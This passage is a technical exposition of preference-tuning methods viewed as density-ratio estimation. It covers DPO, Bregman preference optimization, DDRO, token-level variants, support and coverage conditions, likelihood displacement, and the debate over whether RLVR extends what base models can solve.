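This recipe doesn't carry over directly to preference data, because nobody has samples from the ideal tuned model. The data are pairs of responses and a judge's choice between them. DPO connects such pairs to the ratio through the closed form, which makes each reward equal to $\beta \log w^*(y \mid x)$ plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The second term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model:

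$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta \log w^*(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log w^*(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

Now replace the ideal ratio $w^*$ with the current ratio $w_\theta = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ of the model in training, and minimize the negative log-likelihood of the judges' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log w_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \beta \log w_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

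This is the reward model's loss from before, with $\beta \log w_\theta$ in place of the reward. Each comparison requires four log-probabilities (two responses under two models), and training doesn't require sampling new text.

At the start of training, the tuned model equals the reference model, so every ratio is 1 and the predicted preference is 50%. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training makes the chosen response ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Their relative odds change by a factor of 100, but the predicted preference rises only to 61%, so matching a strong preference at a small $\beta$ requires very large changes in probability.

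The loss also depends only on the two ratios relative to each other, so training can lower both as long as the rejected response's ratio falls faster. The probability these responses lose then goes to responses outside the data.

### The ratio that preferences imply

Kim and colleagues rewrite the DPO optimum so that no reward appears in it. Under Bradley-Terry, $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$ is the odds that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, so

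$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} \left(\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The ideal odds between two responses are the reference model's odds times the judges' odds to the power $1/\beta$. If judges prefer the first response 80% of the time, their odds are 4, so the reference model's odds are multiplied by 4 at $\beta = 1$ and by $4^{10}$, about a million, at $\beta = 0.1$, even though one judge in five prefers the second response. If the first response is 200 tokens long, an average rise of 7% in the probability of each token is enough to produce the larger factor.

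The exponent also magnifies errors in the estimated preference. If the true preference were 75% instead of 80%, the factor would be about 59,000, and at 85% it would be 34 million. Estimating a preference of 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 judgments of the same pair, but preference datasets usually have only one judgment per pair.

Kim and colleagues then treat the fit as density-ratio estimation. Write every comparison with the winner first, and make a copy of each with the order reversed. The ratio of the reversed distribution to the recorded one is

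$$R_{\text{data}} = \frac{P(y_r \succ y_c \mid x)}{P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)}, \qquad \text{and the model's version is} \qquad R_\theta = \left(\frac{w_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{w_\theta(y_c \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Reversing a pair turns $R_\theta$ into $1/R_\theta$, so a single dataset supplies both sets of samples. The Bregman loss becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)R_\theta - h(R_\theta) - h'(1/R_\theta)\big],$$

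and they call the resulting family Bregman preference optimization (BPO). With half the logistic $h$ from the table, the loss is $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which is exactly DPO's. DPO is a logistic regression that learns to tell recorded comparisons from reversed ones.

Kim and colleagues prove that every valid $h$ leads to the same optimum, provided that the network can represent it and that every possible verdict on every pair has nonzero probability. The choice of $h$ does change how strongly each pair affects the log ratio during training. *BSO* gives these weights as $R/(1+R)$ for logistic regression, which DPO uses, $1+R$ for KLIEP and $2R^2 + 2/R$ for LSIF. For a pair that the model already ranks confidently in the judge's order, say $R = 0.01$, the weights are about 0.01, 1.01 and 200. DPO therefore gives that pair almost no weight, while LSIF gives it fifty times the weight it had at the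 start of training.

In the theory, opposite verdicts on the same pair keep this in check. When each pair has only one verdict, the KLIEP and LSIF losses can fall without limit as $R$ approaches zero. DPO's loss has a lower bound, but approaches it only as the ratio becomes infinite. Kim and colleagues saw very large gradients at small ratios, and in their dialogue experiments they kept $R$ from going below 0.01. At $\beta = 0.1$, that limit still lets the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one grow by a factor of $10^{20}$.

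Their own choice of $h$, scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA), has a parameter $\lambda$ that moves its shape between KLIEP's at 0 and LSIF's at 1, and beyond. It also rescales the gradient to match DPO's at the start of training. They tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and GPT-4 judged the answers:

| Training | Win rate against the dataset's preferred answers | Win rate against the fine-tuned model | Entropy of outputs |
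|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 33.5% | – | 3.51 |
| DPO | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.80 |
| KLIEP | 48.5% | 71.5% | 2.90 |
| LSIF | 50.5% | 72.5% | 2.91 |
| SBA | 57.0% | 77.0% | 3.01 |

Higher entropy means more varied outputs, so SBA improved on DPO in both quality and variety. Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty changes the target itself. This gave a win rate of 53.5% but cut entropy to 2.37.

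The numbers come from 100 test prompts, though, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, and the order of the variants is uncertain. The gap was wider on summaries of Reddit posts, where SBA won 61% against the preferred summaries and DPO 47%. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts, adding the new loss to DPO raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 19.1%. Kim and colleagues' best score, 55.9% with Llama 3 8B, is weaker evidence for the density-ratio view because they added the loss to SimPO. This variant of DPO uses the model's average log-probability per token instead of a ratio to a reference model.

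### Safety labels and single tokens

*BSO* extends the identity to data in which each response also has a label for whether it is unsafe. It subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward of unsafe responses, which multiplies the ideal odds by

$$e^{-C(s_1 - s_2)/\beta},$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Suppose that judges find an unsafe answer more helpful than a safe one 80% of the time. With $\beta = 1$ and $C = 2$, the factor in favour of the unsafe answer drops from 4 to 0.54, and tuning now favours the safe one. The logistic $h$ gives SafeDPO, an earlier method whose safety margin its developers had added by hand.

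A large $C$ makes training unstable. *BSO* therefore swaps the two responses when the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, drops pairs in which both are unsafe, and uses a moderate $C$ on the rest. The model can no longer learn from the dropped pairs to avoid both responses, although the ideal model would give both almost no probability.

In tests on models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, the method combined helpfulness and harmlessness better than four baselines, including SafeDPO. In theory, the optimum is the same for every $\lambda$, but on the smaller model $\lambda = 0.2$ worked best, and both scores collapsed at 0.6 and above.

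Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, apply the same idea to single tokens. At each position they treat the winner's next token as preferred to the loser's next token, each given its own preceding text. The identity then acquires an extra factor,

$$\frac{Z(x, \text{loser's text so far})}{Z(x, \text{winner's text so far})},$$

because the two tokens follow different text and the normalizers no longer cancel. One variant trains a small extra network to predict $\log Z$. Another replaces the normalizers with KL divergences, which it estimates from the two models. Either way, the method has to estimate something that DPO was designed to avoid.

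The preference model is also questionable because it multiplies token preferences to get the preference between whole responses. If the first response is preferred with probability 0.8 at each of two tokens, it wins with probability 0.64 and the second wins with probability 0.04, leaving 0.32 assigned to neither. Nguyen and colleagues present the method as a surrogate for judgments of whole responses, which seems the right way to interpret it.

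It did well as a surrogate. Averaged over six benchmarks of general ability, the better variant on each model scored 61.0 with Mistral 7B and 70.5 with Llama 3 8B, compared with 59.3 and 66.2 for DPO. BPO scored slightly below DPO in the same tests, at 58.3 and 65.7. A competing team ran the tests, which measured reasoning and knowledge instead of judged quality. The results therefore don't contradict the win rates of Kim and colleagues, but they do suggest that BPO's advantage over DPO is not general.

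### Good and bad responses without pairs

Many services collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on single answers, and DPO can't use those directly. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, start from such data. Their method, DDRO, assumes that the good responses are samples from a distribution $p^+$, that the bad ones are samples from $p^-$, and that the reference model is a fixed mixture of the two:

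$$\pi_{\text{ref}} = t\,p^+ + (1-t)\,p^-.$$

Here $t$ is the share of the reference model's responses that judges mark as good, and it has to be the same for every prompt. The target of training is $p^+$.

Dividing the mixture by $p^+$ shows how the ratio that a classifier could learn, $g^* = p^-/p^+$, determines the ratio to the reference model:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{p^+} = t + (1-t)\,g^*.$$

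DDRO runs this backwards. It computes $g_\theta = (1/w_\theta - t)/(1-t)$ from the language model's current ratio and puts $g_\theta$ into a Bregman loss over the good and bad responses. The language model itself then serves as the classifier. With the logistic $h$ and $t = 1/2$, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}\big[\log 2 - \log w_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}_{p^-}\big[\log 2 - \log(2 - w_\theta)\big].$$

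The DDRO loss raises the ratio for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. The downward push is strong when the ratio is near 2 and weak when it is near 0. With DPO, by contrast, the loss keeps falling as the rejected response's ratio approaches zero. In practice, the DDRO loss caused gradient spikes, a problem related to the variance of the ratio.

By Bayes' rule, $p^+$ is the reference model conditioned on the judge's approval:

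$$p^+(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w(y \mid x) = \frac{P(\text{good} \mid x, y)}{t} \le \frac{1}{t}.$$

If judges approve of half the reference model's responses, perfect training at most doubles the probability of any response. If they approve of a tenth, the probability increases by at most a factor of 10. This bound follows from the target, so it doesn't require a penalty.

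DPO's target is quite different. In the toy case, let judges go by the true rewards (0, 1, 2 and 0), and let them approve of a response with reward $r$ with probability $\sigma(r - 1)$. Then $t$ is 0.38, and the ideal ratios are:

| Response | Reference probability | Chance of approval | DDRO ratio | DPO ratio, $\beta = 1$ | DPO ratio, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 27% | 0.71 | 0.48 | below 0.001 |
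| B | 0.30 | 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 | below 0.001 |
| C | 0.09 | 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11 |
| D | 0.01 | 27% | 0.71 | 0.48 | below 0.001 |

No DDRO ratio can exceed 2.6, but the improvement is modest. The average chance of approval is 38% under the reference model, 44% under DDRO's target, and 51% and 73% under DPO's two targets. Because approval is noisy, the pool of approved responses still contains many A's, and a model that imitates the pool keeps producing them. If judges go by a flawed proxy, DDRO's smaller shift from the reference model also limits the damage.

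Paired data also fit this scheme. Suppose we draw two responses independently from the reference model, have a judge pick one, and label the winner good and the loser bad. The mixture assumption then holds with $t = 1/2$, and a response's density ratio is twice its chance of beating a random reference response. The target distribution is a noisy form of best-of-two sampling, and its ratio has the same upper limit of 2.

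Higuchi and Suzuki compared DDRO with DPO on pairs built from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with several responses each, scored by GPT-4. For DDRO, they split the pairs without recording which responses had been paired. Across three Pythia models and LLaMA 7B, DDRO had length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates of 60% to 67%, against 56% to 59% for DPO, as judged by a Llama 3 model. DPO did slightly better on three of the four models in both MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These benchmarks don't distinguish the methods well, because the Pythia models were close to guessing on MMLU and solved 3% or fewer of the GSM8K problems.

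DDRO did less well against Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), another method for unpaired data. KTO led by 14 or 15 points on AlpacaEval for every model, though Higuchi and Suzuki describe it as only slightly ahead. They followed the KTO paper in training KTO with ten times DDRO's learning rate, so the two methods may have moved the models different distances from their starting points. DDRO scored higher than KTO for all four models on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions.

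### Tuning as imitation of the winners

The distribution of winning responses also appears in an argument about ordinary RLHF. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, argue that RLHF has been imitating the chosen responses all along. They take a model of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}/Z$ and fit $r$ so that the chosen responses become as likely as possible, which means minimizing

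$$-r(x, y_c) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}.$$

The sum is again the normalizer, approximated here using the two responses in the pair, each weighted one half. Up to a constant, the expression becomes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, the standard loss for a reward model. Reinforcement learning with $\beta = 1$ then moves the language model towards the fitted distribution.

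Two responses give a poor estimate of a sum over all possible text, especially when one of them is the winner. The toy case shows the size of the error. If judges use the true rewards to compare random pairs from the reference model, C wins 80% of its comparisons, so it is 1.6 times as common among the winners as in the reference model. RLHF with the same rewards makes C 3.5 times as common as in the reference model at $\beta = 1$, and 11 times as common at $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF therefore exaggerates the winners' advantage rather than reproducing their distribution, and the exaggeration grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

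Xiao and colleagues also propose direct imitation learning (DIL), which drops the Bradley-Terry assumption. It fits $\log w_\theta$ with a Bregman loss in which the chosen responses represent the numerator and the rejected ones the denominator. They report that it outperforms earlier methods on several benchmarks. By the classical result, however, such a loss moves the ratio towards $p^+/p^-$, which is about 4 for C, whereas imitating the chosen responses would require a ratio of 1.6. DDRO's mixture formula corrects for this difference.

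### What consistency requires

An estimator is statistically consistent if it converges to the right answer as the amount of data grows. Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO converges to $p^+$ without assuming any model of how judges compare responses. Their error bound is discussed in the section on variance. They also prove that methods based on Bradley-Terry can fail. Their counterexample is a cycle of three responses in which judges prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, each with the same probability, which is not one half. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because the three reward differences would have to be equal and add up to zero, which would make each difference zero and each probability one half.

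The counterexample is correct, but DDRO's consistency gives it no useful advantage over DPO there. If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and judges compare random pairs, each response beats one rival as often as it loses to the other, so each wins half its comparisons. The winners then have the same distribution as the reference model, so DDRO converges to the reference model. DPO fits three equal rewards and reaches the same result. DDRO is consistent here because its target is the distribution of winners, which exists whether or not preferences form a cycle, but that distribution contains no information about the cycle.

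DPO is also consistent for its own target if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the comparisons cover every response, and the network can represent the optimum. DDRO replaces the Bradley-Terry condition with the mixture assumption, which is also demanding. Using a single $t$ assumes that judges approve of the same share of responses to easy and hard questions. If the assumed share is one half and the reference model answers a hard question well only 5% of the time, its good answers should become up to 20 times as likely, but the method makes them at most twice as likely.

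The experiments don't satisfy the mixture assumption either. All four models trained on the same fixed collections of responses, and four different reference models cannot all be the same mixture of $p^+$ and $p^-$. When the assumption fails, the loss pulls each ratio towards

$$w = \frac{1}{t + (1-t)\,p^-/p^+}.$$

That is still a sensible adjustment, since it favours responses that are more common among the good examples and never exceeds $1/t$. But multiplying the reference model by it may not give probabilities that sum to 1, and the result is no longer $p^+$. Higuchi and Suzuki also added a smoothing function to the loss to stop the gradient spikes, and the theorem doesn't cover that version. Their benchmark scores are evidence that the modified loss trains decent models on a few tens of thousands of prompts. No one has tested whether training with it would converge to what judges prefer,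 given more data of the same kind.

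## Responses the base model rarely or never gives

The density ratio exists everywhere only if the tuned model gives zero probability to any response the base model cannot produce. Statisticians call this condition absolute continuity. If it fails, more data from the base model won't help, because those responses never appear in it. Suppose a tuned model puts 10% of its probability on such responses, and quality runs from 0 to 1. Reweighted samples from the base model give the other 90%'s contribution to the tuned model's average quality. The 10% could contribute anything from 0 to 0.1, so the average stays uncertain by 0.1 even with unlimited samples.

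### Zero probability and tiny probability

A language model's softmax output layer gives every token a nonzero probability, so the practical limit is effective support, meaning the responses likely to appear in a feasible number of samples. A response with probability $10^{-12}$ under the reference model has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a million samples, and an even chance would take about 700 billion. If a tuned model gives that response once in a hundred answers, the ratio of its tuned probability to its reference probability is $10^{10}$, even though no rater has compared it with another response.

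Even an ordinary 200-token answer usually has a probability far below $10^{-12}$ under the base model. A million samples will still contain many answers that resemble it, and a reward model can generalize from those. It has few or no similar samples to generalize from when a whole kind of response is rare, such as all the correct solutions to a hard problem.

Sampling settings can also make a response's probability exactly zero. Top-p sampling at 0.95, a common setting, draws at each step only from the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. A response that includes a token excluded at its step will never appear, although the softmax gives it a positive probability.

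### Three levels of weak support

In their survey of density ratios for sequences, Chen and colleagues distinguish three levels of weak support:

| Level | Condition | What samples from the reference model can still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Non-coverage | Some responses have positive probability under the tuned model and zero under the reference model | Upper and lower bounds on averages |
| Thin overlap | The ratio exists everywhere but has no upper limit | Estimates that converge, often slowly |
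| Singularity | Some set of responses holds all of the tuned model's probability and none of the reference model's | No consistent estimate of the ratio |

Strictly speaking, a softmax model with a length limit belongs in none of these rows. It has finitely many possible responses, all with positive probability, so its ratio has a largest value. But that value can be extremely large, so in practice the model behaves as if the overlap were thin, and the variance of the ratio grows quickly with length. Top-p sampling also makes non-coverage possible.

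In their survey, Chen and colleagues incorrectly claim that if the target process can take a single step that the data process cannot, the two distributions over whole sequences are mutually singular. Their proof only finds a set of sequences with positive probability under the target process and zero probability under the data process. This rules out absolute continuity, but singularity would require that set to hold all of the target process's probability.

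Suppose a tuned model copies the reference model, except that it opens 1% of its answers with a token the reference model can't produce. The density ratio is undefined for that 1% and equals 0.99 for every other answer. The two distributions still overlap by 99%, whereas singular distributions don't overlap at all, and the average of a quality scored between 0 and 1 is uncertain by only 0.01. If the tuned model instead had a 1% chance of producing such a token at every position, 13% of its 200-token answers would contain none. This share approaches zero as answers get longer, so the two distributions can come close to singularity when such tokens can appear at many positions, but generally not when they can appear at only one.

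### What DPO leaves undetermined

Preference data leave out responses that the reference model can produce, because each prompt usually comes with only a few rated responses. In the toy case, suppose that judges compare only A and B, and prefer B 73% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the tuned model makes B 1.36 times as likely as A. A model with 0.382 on A and 0.518 on B satisfies this, as does one with 0.042 on A, 0.058 on B and the remaining 0.90 on D. The four probabilities must sum to 1, so three numbers determine them, and these comparisons fix only one, the ratio of B to A.

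Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, use an even starker example. Their reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only comparison prefers the first response to the second. If the tuned model gives those two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\right),$$

which is smallest at $b = 0$ for any positive $a$. A model that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 is therefore optimal. RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, can't end up there, because any probability on the third response makes the KL penalty infinite. Xu and colleagues conclude that every PPO solution also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some DPO solutions are impossible for PPO.

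This argument depends on a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax rules out. Without the zero, any model that minimizes the DPO loss is also the exact RLHF optimum for the reward $\beta \log w$, which fits the comparisons equally well. Nothing in the comparisons stops a reward model from giving an unrated response a very high score. In practice, RLHF has the advantage that once the tuned model starts to produce the unrated response, RLHF samples it and applies the KL penalty to it, whereas ordinary DPO never samples from the model.

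In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of a response outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. When they tuned Llama 2 7B on safety comparisons, the model gave safe answers 55% of the time with DPO and 99.5% with PPO. Fine-tuning it on safe answers from the same dataset before DPO brought the training data closer to what the model would write itself, and the safety rate rose to 72%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers, and then pairs with two safe answers, raised the rate to 96%, but removing the safe pairs made the answers less helpful.

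The gap was wider on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. With 1,000 attempts and ten submissions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22% after PPO and none after DPO, which left it writing meaningless snippets. But PPO trained on the model's own programs, while DPO trained on programs from the dataset. The result is therefore good evidence that DPO can fail badly on text far from what the model would write, but weaker evidence that the loss alone caused the failure.

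### Likelihood displacement

When DPO lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, the probability of other responses must rise. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for training in which the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

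DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even when the training data is one prompt with two single-token answers. Razin and colleagues asked small models whether they agreed with a statement, then used DPO to train them to prefer "No" to "Never". In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that became more likely.

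They trace this to the geometry of the model. A language model turns the text so far into a hidden vector, and the score of each token $z$ is the inner product of that vector with the token's own vector $W_z$. A DPO step moves the hidden vector in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the rejected one. The log-probability of any other token $z$ then changes in proportion to

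$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle,$$

apart from a shift that is the same for all of them.

A made-up example shows how "Yes" can gain. Suppose the first coordinate of each token vector represents agreement and the second represents emphasis, with "No" at $(-1, 0)$, "Never" at $(-1.2, 0.5)$ and "Yes" at $(1, 0)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector by the difference between their token vectors, $(0.2, -0.5)$. If the token vectors stay fixed, the score of "Yes" rises by 0.2, that of "No" falls by 0.2, and that of "Never" falls by 0.49. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but the model is now more likely to answer "Yes", because the two negative answers share most of their meaning and the subtraction cancels it.

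For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score. Add up the model's hidden vectors over all positions of the preferred response to get $H^+$, do the same for the rejected response to get $H^-$, and compute

$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

They trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, chosen by this score. The higher the score, the more probability the preferred responses lost. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a predictor, did not predict these losses.

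In the most worrying result, safety training meant only to make a model refuse unsafe prompts made it refuse less often. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt, and labelled refusals as better than non-refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and fell similarly on held-out prompts. The model wrote both answers itself, so unfamiliar text can't explain the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

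Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that chosen and rejected responses in test data were both much less likely after DPO than before.

However, a preferred response should sometimes lose probability. In the toy case at $\beta = 0.5$, B beats A in most comparisons, but the ideal density ratios are 0.20 for B and 0.03 for A, so both should lose probability to C and D. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single DPO step raises a response's probability if it wins more often than the current model predicts and lowers it if it wins less often. A response that wins 60% of its comparisons should therefore lose probability if the model predicts 70%. The damage in the refusal experiment came from which responses gained probability.

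Several researchers have nevertheless tried to keep the preferred response from falling. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, a group that overlaps with the survey's, start from the gradient. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser with respect to the model's parameters. Whatever the loss, it enters the update only through two weights, $d_w$ for raising the winner and $d_l$ for lowering the loser. With very small steps, the two log-probabilities $z_w$ and $z_l$ change at the rates

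$$\dot z_w = d_w\|s_w\|^2 - d_l\langle s_w, s_l\rangle, \qquad \dot z_l = d_w\langle s_w, s_l\rangle - d_l\|s_l\|^2.$$

The second term in the winner's rate is a drag. The two gradients usually point in similar directions, so lowering the loser also lowers the winner. If $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between them, and is positive, the winner holds steady or rises while the loser holds steady or falls when

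$$\rho\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

Chen, Wu and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. DPO always uses equal weights, so $d_w/d_l = 1$. If the gradients have equal length, 1 is always inside the band. But if $\rho = 0.8$ and the loser's gradient is 1.5 times as long as the winner's, the band runs from 1.2 to about 1.9, so 1 is below it and DPO pushes the winner down. This fits what Razin and colleagues observed in high-similarity pairs, where the rejected response was often the longer one, since a longer response adds up gradients over more tokens.

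Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two weights during training to bring their ratio into the band. It can be added to an existing loss. It usually kept the winner's probability from falling, and benchmark performance improved in several settings. They also found that losses derived from density-ratio estimation, including DDRO and BPO, avoided the joint decline more often than DPO did. With DDRO, $d_w/d_l$ has risen from 1 to 3 by the time the loser is half as likely as under the reference model.

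The band applies only to the two responses in a pair. Probability removed from the losing response can still go to a response that nobody has rated, and the condition doesn't determine which one. Chen, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that protecting the winning response isn't always best.

### What pretraining guarantees about coverage

Tuning is safer and easier if the model already gives good responses often enough to be sampled, which depends largely on pretraining. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how well ordinary next-token training provides for this. They measure it with the coverage profile,

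$$\operatorname{Cov}_N = P_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

where $\pi_D$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat\pi$ the trained model. It is the share of the data's responses that the model gives at most $1/N$ as often as the data do, so low values are good. The coverage coefficient averages a ratio, whereas the profile counts how often a ratio is large. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ sampling succeeds when the profile is low for the responses that the task requires, and fails when it is high.

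Prediction loss isn't a reliable guide to this quantity. Up to a constant, the loss is the average of $\log(\pi_D/\hat\pi)$ over the data, and very different models can have the same average. For example, one model might give every response in the data $1/e$ of its probability under $\pi_D$, while another gives 90% of them the right probability and the other 10% only $e^{-10}$ of theirs, about 1 part in 22,000. Both have a KL divergence of 1 from the data, but at $N = 1{,}000$ the first model misses nothing and the second misses 10%.

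A general inequality does connect the two measures:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_N \le \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_D \,\|\, \hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

This guarantee is very weak for long text, because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An error of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over 1,000 tokens, and $N$ would then have to be about $e^{101}$ to guarantee that the model misses at most 10% of responses. In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse during training while the KL divergence kept improving, and coverage predicted success better than the KL divergence did when $N$ was large.

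The loss can also be very large when coverage is nearly complete. A response that makes up 0.1% of the data has a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 examples. If it is absent, a model that fits the sample exactly gives it zero probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, even though the model has missed only 0.1% of the data.

The main theorem generalizes this. For a model that fits $n$ training examples as well as its class allows, with high probability,

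$$\operatorname{Cov}_N \lesssim \frac{1}{\log N}\cdot\frac{\text{complexity at a fine scale}}{n} + \frac{\text{complexity at a coarse scale}}{n}.$$

Complexity here is the logarithm of the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to a given precision. The full bound also has small terms for the precision and the chance of failure. It doesn't depend explicitly on response length, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to it. The proof relies on the logarithm in the loss. If a model gives a training example $N$ times less probability than the true distribution does, its loss on that example is $\log N$ higher. A model that did this on many examples would fit the data worse than the true distribution does, so training wouldn't have selected it.

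The theorem assumes that some model in the class matches the data distribution exactly and that training finds the best fit. Large neural networks are also extremely complex by this measure, so the numerical bound is very loose. More importantly for preference tuning, the guarantee covers only what the training text contains. If 10% of the text's answers to a problem are correct, a model with good coverage will produce correct answers often enough to find by sampling, but if none are correct, the theorem doesn't imply that the model will produce any.

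### Does reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks each answer right or wrong. Researchers can therefore count the problems a model solves before and after training to test whether tuning only reweights what the base model could already do. These tests cover mathematics, code and similar checkable tasks, but not human preferences, where successes can't be counted in a comparable way. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a problem with success probability $p$, it is $1 - (1-p)^k$, so a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92% on that problem.

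Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 attempts. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found a valid solution for 24. They concluded that the base model sets the limit for current RLVR.

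With a pass-or-fail reward, the closed-form solution for ideal reweighting multiplies the odds of success on every problem by $e^{1/\beta}$, so pass@k should rise at every $k$. The lost problems therefore come from training that departs from the formula. Even if the base model limits what tuning can achieve, that limit could be very loose. At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which would take a problem from one success in a million attempts to about 2%. Given 256 attempts, the base model would almost never solve it and the ideal tuned model nearly always would, so reweighting alone could look like a new ability.

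*ProRL* argues in reply that much longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve. *Scaling Up RL*, a separate 2025 report on prolonged training, describes gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reweighting could also produce these gains in performance by domain.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a fall in pass@256 is a poor test of new ability. RLVR often samples eight attempts per problem at each step, and a problem with even one success already has a pass@256 close to 1. Further training on it can't raise that figure much but still narrows the model's range of answers. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.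 When they updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

They also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary RLVR, though a larger number stopped being solvable. The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence of new ability than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing all 256.

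Some of the original evidence has also weakened. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) retested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. At the usual limits on answer length, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Length limits can badly distort the comparison. At 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 31% of its attempts, compared with 12% for its RLVR version.

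Yang then raised the limit to 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that were not in the training data of DeepScaleR, one of the models. Two smaller studies from November 2026 also reached opposite results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B through training on GSM8K. *What Broke & Why* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

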